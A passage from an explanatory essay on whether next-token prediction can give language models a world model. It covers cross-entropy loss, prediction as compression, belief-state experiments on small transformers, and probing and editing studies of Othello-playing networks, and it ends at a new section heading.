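# Whether next-token prediction alone can yield a world model, and whether people learn by prediction

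## What next-token prediction is, and three things "world model" can mean

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers first train language models, including those behind today's chatbots, on next-token prediction, in which the model receives the beginning of a text and must assign a high probability to the piece, or token, that comes next. They train many video models similarly, to predict missing or future frames. Any training goal that scores a model on guessing a hidden or future part of its data is called a prediction objective.

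Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn from next-token prediction. Some, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, think a system can't predict text really well without representing the world that the text describes. Others think that prediction yields shallow regularities, or that people learn in a different way altogether. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks language alone is too poor a source to learn from, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton holds that people and animals learn from the consequences of their own actions. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, as Melanie Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

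### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix a list of allowed tokens, called the vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer cuts every text into entries from that list. The model takes the sequence so far and gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give 1/4 to "mat", 1/8 to "floor" and 1/10 to "sofa", and divide the rest among thousands of unlikely tokens. To produce text, a second program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

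The score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/4 on the right token costs 2 bits, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and full certainty in the right token costs nothing. The loss on a whole text is the average cost per token, so a two-token text with those first two probabilities scores 1.5 bits. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is 2 raised to that average. Here it comes to about 2.8, as though the model had been choosing each time among 2.8 equally likely tokens. (Most machine-learning code uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

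This scoring rule rewards probabilities that match the real frequencies. Suppose that after some phrase "tea" follows three times in four and "coffee" once in four. A model that assigns them probabilities of exactly 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A model that gives 1/2 to each has an average loss of 1 bit. One that gives "tea" 99 per cent and "coffee" 1 per cent averages 1.67 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits whenever "coffee" follows. No model can average less than 0.81 bits, since the phrase doesn't determine the next word. Real text has such a minimum too, but its value is unknown, a difficulty that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes in remarks quoted in Mint's *Explained*.

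The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For each stretch of training text, the computer runs the network, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and works backwards through the chain to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/4, the step pushes that token's score up with a strength of 3/4 (the shortfall from certainty) and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the model already predicted the right token with near certainty, the weights barely change. The whole procedure consists of repeating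 these steps over an enormous body of text, and none of the steps is specific to grammar, geography or the rules of chess.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and broadest phase, which consists almost entirely of next-token prediction. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers adjust the model using example conversations, human ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic check or a human judge grades the attempt, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more probable. The model therefore learns from its own attempts, and the grade depends on whether an attempt worked, not on whether it resembles a document someone wrote.

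In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, Pachocki says that pretraining creates a model's capabilities and that prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then draws them out. The evidence is OpenAI's own record of log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could make use of written-out reasoning. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI measured these values on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. They can't be compared directly with values for other companies' models, because a different tokenizer or test text gives a different number.

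But loss and capability do not always improve together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 by comparing models' pretraining losses with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 133 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's own curve that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, and that pretraining began to improve markedly again only with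 GPT-5.3.

When a finished chatbot solves a physics problem, its success is evidence about pretraining and post-training together. To learn whether next-token prediction alone can yield a world model, we have to examine a model that has had no post-training, or compare the same model before and after it. Kaplan's index scores fit two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 things that GPT-4o's pretraining never supplied, or it may have made usable what was already there, as Pachocki's picture suggests. These explanations imply opposite conclusions about what prediction can do.

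### Where the term "world model" comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea in 1943, in *The Nature of Explanation*. He argued that thought predicts events in three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to further ones, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Machines could already do this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it adds up oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the water does. For Craik, a model is a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. If an animal carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head, it can try out alternatives there, which is cheaper and safer than, for example, building a bridge and sending a train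 across to see whether it holds.

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* turned something close to this into an algorithm with two neural networks. The first, the controller, chooses actions and has to keep certain "pain" inputs low. The second receives the last input and the controller's action and predicts the next input. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual inputs. The second network has to predict ordinary inputs as well as pain because actions usually lead to pain by changing the surroundings, and the controller can improve only if the whole path from action to pain can be traced back. Schmidhuber called this a "full environmental model". In the same year, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, by Thrun, Möller and Linden, used the term "world model" for a network that learns about an unknown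 environment by interacting with it and is then used for planning.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did much to popularize the term. It describes a system built to drive a simulated racing car. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of a car steered at random. They trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, and a second to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action taken, and a running memory of earlier frames and actions. Neither network was given the score. They then added a controller, a single layer with 867 adjustable numbers, and optimized it for driving well. The two networks had more than four million adjustable numbers between them. A single-layer controller that received only the compressed frame wobbled, cut corners and averaged 632 points. When it also received the second network's memory, which carries information about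 what is likely to happen next, it averaged 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task. In another game, they trained the controller entirely inside the second network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then transferred it to the real game.

Action is part of the idea at each of these stages. Craik's animal tries out what it might do, and both of the later systems take an action as an input. Pretraining on text has no separate input for actions, which is one reason the term became contentious when people applied it to language models. By then the term had also taken on other meanings. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in reinforcement learning it often means just a learned rule for what state follows an action, paired with a predictor of reward, while people in computer vision use it for video generators. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that two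 papers can both report strong progress on "world models" and have no comparable results. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in order to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Few would deny that language models have a world model in this sense, so the disagreement is over narrower claims.

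### The three senses

In standard notation, a chess game might begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Each entry names the square a piece has moved to, with N for knight, B for bishop and no letter for a pawn. The last move puts White's bishop on b5, where it attacks the black knight on c6. A language model trained on game records receives only strings like this one, never a board, and learns to predict the next entry.

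In the first sense, a world model is a **state representation**, meaning that the model internally encodes the current situation. Here that includes whose turn it is and which piece stands on which square, much of which isn't in the record, such as the black rook still in its corner. It also includes facts that a photograph of the board wouldn't show, such as whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle.

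A **transition model**, the second sense, can work out the next state from the current state and an action. If White's bishop takes the knight, the bishop stands on c6, the knight is gone and it is Black's turn. The model must get this right for bad moves as well as good ones, including moves that no player in the training records made in that position. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes the first two senses as state and dynamics.

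The third sense is an **explanatory model**, which uses the compact laws or causes behind the data and applies them to new tasks. White might want to take that knight because it guards the black pawn on e5, and an unguarded pawn can be captured. The same reason holds in thousands of positions that look nothing like this one, and would hold on a larger board. It also has to be combined with other reasons. If White takes the knight, Black recaptures with the pawn from d7. If White then takes the pawn on e5, the black queen can move to d4 and attack two white pieces at once, which wins the pawn back. Someone who has only memorised that bishops often go to b5 knows none of these reasons. Mitchell describes a similar lack in a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. Its designers found that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because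 rulers and malignant lesions tended to occur together in the training photographs.

Some of these can exist without the others. A newspaper diagram shows only the state of a game. A program that enforces the rules can compute the result of every legal move but has no basis for preferring one. A commentator who has lost track of a rook may still explain why unguarded pieces get captured. Older chess programs got their state and rules from the programmer. Gary Marcus recounts in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that Alan Turing's chess program, designed in the 1940s, kept a model of the game and updated it after every move. The question for a next-token predictor is whether any such model forms as a by-product of lowering the loss.

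The three senses roughly parallel a scale that Mitchell takes from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. The lowest level is a look-up table, a stock of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will stand relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The orrery matches a transition model only loosely, because it merely runs forward, whereas a transition model in the sense used here must respond to a choice of action.

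A look-up table that stores every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe can give the next position without error, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their criteria, which cover only the first sense of "world model", therefore concern what happens inside the network. A simple function must be able to compute the state of the world from the network's internal activity, and no equally simple function may be able to compute it from the raw input. In the chess record, the second condition excludes the bishop, since "Bb5" already gives its square. A rook's position after thirty moves and several exchanges would be a better test. Other researchers judge by the network's behaviour instead, and the two standards can give different results for the same network.

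*From Tokens to States* (2026) defines terms so that every language model has a transition model. It treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the new state is the old text with one token added. The mathematics is correct, and the paper itself calls the transition trivial. This transition describes how a list of moves gets longer, while the three senses of "world model" concern the board on which the moves are played.

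## Why perfect prediction would require a model of what produced the data

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known reason to expect that a model trained on lists of chess moves would come to represent the board. In March 2023, he disagreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever said that a system which is good at guessing the next token must understand the "underlying reality" that produced it. The statistics of a text come from whatever made someone write it, so a system can't capture those statistics fully without capturing their causes. Because people write the text, those causes include their thoughts, feelings and ideas, which Sutskever believed a predictor could deduce. A model that had deduced them might even guess what a person far more capable than any real writer would do.

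*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes a conversation in which Sutskever gave Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the example of a detective novel. The book is full of characters and clues, and on the last page the detective announces who committed the crime. Sutskever argued that anyone who can predict that name has understood the story. He also recalled an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned only to predict the next character of text in Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

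### Prediction as compression

The argument can be made more precise by treating a predictor as a way of compressing data. A good code gives short strings of bits to likely messages and long strings to unlikely ones. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out that the best possible length for a message to which a model gives probability P is −log₂ P bits. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) points out that this is also the formula for the cross-entropy loss. An ideal code based on a model therefore stores a text in as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so lowering the loss is the same as shrinking the compressed file. A receiver with a copy of the model can compute the same probabilities and decode the text exactly.

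An extreme case shows why compression might lead to understanding. In a million digits of pi, each digit appears about equally often, so a method that only counts digits saves almost nothing beyond what it gains from the file using just ten symbols. A short program that computes pi can replace the whole file. Sutskever told Huang that very good compression has to extract all the "hidden secrets" in the data. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that he later made compression the core of a talk at Berkeley's Simons Institute. The idea is much older than language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Shannon to a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test, and then to the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia.

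Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mostly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG and FLAC, designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5 and 30.3 per cent. The regularities that a text predictor learns to exploit evidently also occur outside text. But these figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which a receiver would also need, so they don't show that the model has learned anything as compact as the program for pi.

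### The part of the loss that training can remove

Suppose that the source of a text gives each possible next token a probability p, and the model gives it q. The average loss is the sum of −p log₂ q over all tokens. Adding and subtracting p log₂ p splits it in two:

average loss = Σ p log₂ (1/p) + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first sum is the entropy of the source, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss that comes from using q when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. In the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee", the entropy, and so the lowest possible loss, is 0.81 bits, and the two poorer models have KL divergences of 0.19 and 0.86 bits. For a whole body of text, the extra loss is the average KL divergence over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical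 Understanding of Transformer Attention*).

Training can lower only the second sum. Any improvement therefore brings the model's probabilities closer to those of the source, and once the easy regularities are used up, further improvement has to come from the difficult ones. (The same formula explains why *LLMZip*, a 2023 paper that used the model LLaMA-7B to estimate the entropy of English, could give only an upper bound: *LLMZip* (2023) measured both sums together.)

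The pseudonymous writer Gwern described this progression in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character. Learning letter frequencies reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that, even large improvements in sense reduce the loss only slightly. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit compared with a model that always gets it right. Averaged over the essay's slightly longer version of the sentence, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is dead reduces the loss by far less. People predict the next character better than the models of the time did, at perhaps 0.7 bits, and Gwern argued that closing the remaining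 gap must require a grasp of causality, common sense and the ability to follow other people's intentions.

These amounts can be very small. In the detective novel, if six suspects are equally plausible, a model that hasn't followed the clues incurs a loss of 2.6 bits on the culprit's name. In a book of 100,000 tokens, that raises the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per token.

But the decomposition doesn't rank the remaining regularities by depth. A telephone number that appears on thousands of web pages is also structure in the source, and memorising it also lowers the loss. Gwern had doubted the argument partly because a model might keep memorising literal facts without ever learning anything more abstract, or because the subtle regularities might need more text than exists. The formula doesn't rule out either possibility.

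### Tracking a hidden state

A small example shows what the best predictor has to keep track of. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses it repeatedly. The predictor sees only the results.

Before the first toss, the best forecast of heads is 50 per cent. If the coin lands heads, there is a 90 per cent probability that it is the first coin, which produces heads nine times as often as the second. The forecast of another head averages over both possibilities and is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This number combines the behaviour of the coins with uncertainty about which one is being tossed, so it matches neither coin's own rate of heads. A second head would raise the forecast to 89 per cent, while a tail would bring it back to 50. The sequences HT and TH are equally likely under either coin,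 so they lead to the same forecast. Only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters, as Chedid shows for a similar pair of coins.

A belief state is a set of probabilities for the possible hidden states. The term doesn't imply consciousness or conviction. A predictor that ignores the past and always gives heads a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A predictor that uses only the latest toss averages 0.68 bits. One that updates its belief state after every toss approaches 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin whose bias is known, and no predictor can do better in the long run.

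In this example, anyone who knows the forecast can calculate the belief, which is the probability of each coin. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a sequence in which the forecast for the next digit doesn't determine the belief. The sequence endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and the observer joins at an unknown point. After 01, the random digit must come next. After 10, either digit could have been the random one, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two histories lead to different forecasts later. If a 0 comes next, the digit after that is certainly 0 for the first history (now 010) and certainly 1 for the second (now 100).

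Training scores only the next token, but a model that treated 01 and 10 as equivalent would predict less accurately one step later. A next-token objective can therefore reward a model for retaining information about the more distant future.

### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks contain belief states. They generated data with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. The first model, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. After each letter, the observer updates the belief by multiplying the probability of each current state by the chance that this state emits the letter and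 moves to a given next state, adding up the results for each next state, and rescaling them to total 1. Plotting the beliefs that result from every possible sequence produces a fractal, a figure that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller sizes.

They then trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, to predict the next letter. At each position the network holds 64 numbers, called activations, which each layer adds to. The researchers fitted a linear probe, which estimates the probability of each of the three hidden states as a weighted sum of the activations. When plotted, these estimates closely matched the predicted fractal. The fractal was absent in an untrained network and emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the loss fell. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When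 they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the picture collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle, so the probe had not imposed the shape itself.

In Mess3, as with the coins, the forecast determines the belief, but in their second process many belief states give the same next-token forecast. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and an observer can be in any of 36 belief states. The trained network kept these states distinct, so it held information about later tokens that it didn't need to predict the next one. No single layer contained all of the distinctions, but the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and only loosely matched the distances between forecasts (0.31).

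This is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce a representation of the state, including uncertainty about it. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism that updates the beliefs. Low loss also doesn't force a transformer to store the beliefs so neatly, although ordinary training led to that result here. A transformer can look back at the whole text at each step, and one researcher has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit process without a linear representation of the belief states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) cites a theorem that next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state in the transformer's hidden state.

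Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same thing in six open-source language models not trained on such processes. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models and found that linear probes could recover the belief states, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the current belief with the encoding of another, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief, while random beliefs had no such effect. The models' forecasts were good but not perfect, typically about as accurate as the best forecast from the last few letters. The researchers had also selected the processes for their low randomness and distinctive geometry. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary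 language and also finds a belief state, for a single hidden variable planted in the text.

### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

For some worlds, perfect next-token prediction is provably enough to recover the world's structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds that are finite automata, such as board games. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, a rule for which tokens each state allows, and a rule for which state each token leads to. A model recovers the automaton if, after every legal history, it can produce all the legal continuations of any length and no illegal ones. Vafa and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the model gets the set of legal next tokens right after every legal history. A continuation is legal only if each step in it is legal, so a model that is always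 right about the next step is also right about longer continuations.

This guarantees that the network behaves like a transition model, the second sense of "world model", but doesn't show how it does so. The network only has to separate possible tokens from impossible ones correctly, not assign them correct probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if that separation is even slightly inexact.

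Vafa and colleagues show this with cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into a seven-column grid until it is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal if the column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but with 1,000 rows it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. A column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so it is full in only one of 1,001 cases, and all seven columns have room in about 99.3 per cent of possible boards.

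The loss can be just as uninformative. If the players choose at random among the open columns, this model's probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills, late in the game. Until then its KL divergence is zero, so a model that counted every disk would score no better.

Different boards can allow the same next moves for a long time. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues examine, the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on one and illegal on the other is four moves long, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate them. A test of single moves therefore hardly ever reveals the difference. The same problem occurs outside games. When the researchers trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes, almost all the turns the models predicted were legal, but the models' implicit street map was incoherent.

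### How much of the world a perfect predictor would need

Ray Solomonoff's method, which Chedid also describes, is a mathematically ideal predictor, though no computer can carry it out. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. For any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the method's total extra loss stays below some fixed number of bits, however long the sequence grows. It predicts using models of the source, as Sutskever's argument would suggest.

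A real model has limited capacity and training, and learns what *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) calls a "shadow" of the data distribution. Where that shadow is inaccurate matters as much as how inaccurate it is. The KL divergence weights each context by its frequency, so errors in a context that occurs once in a billion tokens hardly affect it, and errors in one that never occurs don't affect it at all. Even a perfect predictor of human chess games could therefore respond absurdly to a move that human players never make, which a transition model would also have to handle.

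A high loss doesn't prove that a network lacks a model of the source, either. Chedid divides the extra loss into a part caused by information that the internal representation has discarded and a part caused by errors in turning that representation into a forecast. If a representation merges histories that call for a 90 per cent forecast with equally common ones that call for 10 per cent, this adds 0.53 bits per toss to the loss, no matter what the rest of the network does. But a network can also encode the right belief and turn it into a poor forecast. Balcells and colleagues found signs of this. In most cases, a simple readout trained on an intermediate layer gave better forecasts than the language model's own output.

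Predicting data can also require abilities that producing it did not. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observe that the author of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, while the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. To reproduce this difference, they generated sequences from random tables of the probability that one symbol follows another. They showed a transformer only part of the table, followed by the sequence. The transformer learned to use the part it was given, and later also learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols that had already appeared, which the program that generated the data never had to do. This supports Sutskever's claim that a predictor isn't limited to copying the abilities of whoever wrote its data.

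The same paper gives a reason to doubt that prediction leads to an explanatory model. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step according to one short rule, which can create patterns that travel and collide. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict such a row many steps ahead. Those that had to predict the final state directly seem to have learned an increasingly elaborate collection of patterns. A version that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, but only when it had enough computing power. It had probably found the short rule. A learner with limited computing power may therefore reach a lower loss by learning many patterns than by learning the rule that produced the data.

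Their chess experiment shows that the loss can be a poor measure of this. They trained some models on games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second group had a worse loss, because it is harder to work out the moves from the final position than the reverse. But after further training on new tasks, the second group judged which side was ahead much more accurately than the first, and solved chess puzzles equally well.

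Even with unlimited computing power, a language model would still have to match what people write. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that the correct continuation of a text is whatever would follow it on the internet, true or not. After "5 + 4 =" that is usually 9. After "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, the likeliest continuation is a remark that nobody has found one. A model that contained the solution would raise its loss by writing it down. When a mistaken belief is popular, a perfect predictor would have to reproduce the mistake as often as people write it.

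Facts about the world matter for predicting text wherever they affect what people write. Printed tide times for next month have to be right, for example, so a model that predicts them must either have memorised them or be able to work them out. Much of physics, medicine and everyday life affects text in this way. But a great deal also happens that nobody records, or that is recorded only by people who misunderstand it. Sutton argues that imitating people is not the same as modelling the world, so he rejects any inference from a model of the writers to a model of the world.

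Text may also be consistent with more than one account of what produced it. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities. No amount of prediction can distinguish between these models, and their networks could learn only the smallest structure that the sequences required. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* makes the same point about inferring human psychology from the internet, where millions of authors and much noise leave many hypotheses open. Scientists can run experiments to decide between hypotheses, but a model given a fixed body of text can only assign each one the probability that the text supports. Those probabilities may stay spread over many hypotheses however good the model's predictions become.

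## What has been found inside models trained only to predict

Researchers can examine real networks directly. The belief-state experiments did this with probes, which read a quantity out of the activations, and activation edits, which change that quantity to test whether the network's output changes with it. Both methods are easiest to check in a board game, where anyone can work out the true state.

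The standard case is Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, starting with four discs on the board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. If A4 is empty, B4 holds a white disc and C4 holds a black one, Black can play A4, which turns B4 black. The record of the game lists only the squares where players placed discs, so it doesn't include B4's new colour.

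Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on 20 million such records. A program had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The network received no rules and no board, and the squares' names were 60 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input showed that B4 lies next to C4. After training, the network's top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

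### Reading the board with a probe

To look for a representation of the board inside the network, Li and colleagues ran it on many games and recorded the 512 activations at the current move after each layer. They used the rules of Othello to work out the true board for each recorded position. Then, for each square, they trained a small classifier to predict from the 512 activations whether the square was black, white or empty. This training left Othello-GPT unchanged. They tested the classifiers on positions held back from training.

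The best classifiers, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Always answering "empty" would get about 47 per cent wrong. The same kind of classifier, trained on the activations of a network with random weights, got about 26 per cent wrong. This is the fairer comparison, because even a random network mixes the moves into its activations, and the classifier can work out part of the board from them. Only the improvement from 26 to 1.7 per cent is therefore evidence of what Othello-GPT had learned.

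Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could classify up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move.

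The new labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the game because the same rules apply to both players. A disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" each turn, and a probe that computes a weighted sum can't reverse its meaning to match. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong categories.

A square's colour is a much stronger test than whether the square is empty, because an empty square is just one that doesn't appear in the list of moves. A disc's colour depends on what has happened since it was placed, so testing for colour comes closer to meeting Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's second condition.

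### Changing the board with an edit

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. The right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A probe tests only whether a pattern of activations carries information about something. On the philosophical account they describe, the pattern represents that thing only if it also influences behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task and can be wrong.

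Editing the network's activations tests whether it uses the board code to predict moves. In the earlier example, Black can play A4 because C4 is black. If C4 were white, nothing would close that line, and A4 would be illegal unless another line allowed it. The researchers adjust the activations until the probe reads C4 as white, then let the network finish its calculation. They compare its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. To pass, the predictions have to change to match those moves. If the network did not use the board code, it would still predict moves for the original board, and if the edit had merely damaged the network, it would make errors of all kinds.

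Li and colleagues tested this edit on 1,000 positions. Without it, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. With it, the average fell to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edit cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, because no sequence in its training data could lead to them.

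The linear code makes editing much simpler. A linear probe for "C4 is mine" consists of 512 weights, one for each activation. Adding a multiple of those weights to the activations pushes the network's encoding of C4 towards "mine". Nanda and colleagues used this method to reduce the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead of changing its colour, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. These experiments also bear on the third condition, because the edited board no longer matches the game the network received, and the network's predictions follow the edited board.

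### A board that the network does not use

A probe can read information from a network even when editing that information does not steer the network's output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of several sizes. Even the smallest, with one layer, predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But editing the network's representation of the board steered moves in a four-layer network and not in a one-layer network.

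The likely reason is that a one-layer network has no later layer that could use the board. Its only layer is followed by just a weighted sum, which turns activations into a score for each move. Whether A4 is legal depends on a combination of squares (A4 empty, B4 white and C4 black), and a weighted sum of separate squares can't detect combinations. Similarly, in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, probes are nearly at their most accurate but edits have no effect, presumably because the network has already computed its moves by then.

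### Other networks and other rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven had error rates below 0.1 per cent. Versions already trained on ordinary text often learned Othello more slowly than versions that started from random weights.

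Yuan and Søgaard also mapped one model's activations onto another's and found similarities of 69 to 97 per cent. This method compares the models with each other and never with a board, so in one respect it is weaker evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. Two networks that process the same list of moves could resemble each other for many reasons. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose an illegal move 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so what they had in common can't have been a fully accurate grasp of the game.

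In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give better evidence that the code is general. They trained each network on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The same moves produce different boards in the two games, yet a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe.

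In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The similarity between the two sets of probe weights was 0.03 at first and 0.98 after a rotation, which preserves the distances and angles within a set. Random weights given the same treatment reached 0.68. The network had learned nearly the same internal board for both games, although the tokens were different.

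The finding extends beyond Othello to chess. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that researchers have used linear probes to read pieces and squares from chess-playing networks, and that editing these representations changes move probabilities in predictable ways.

### Many small rules

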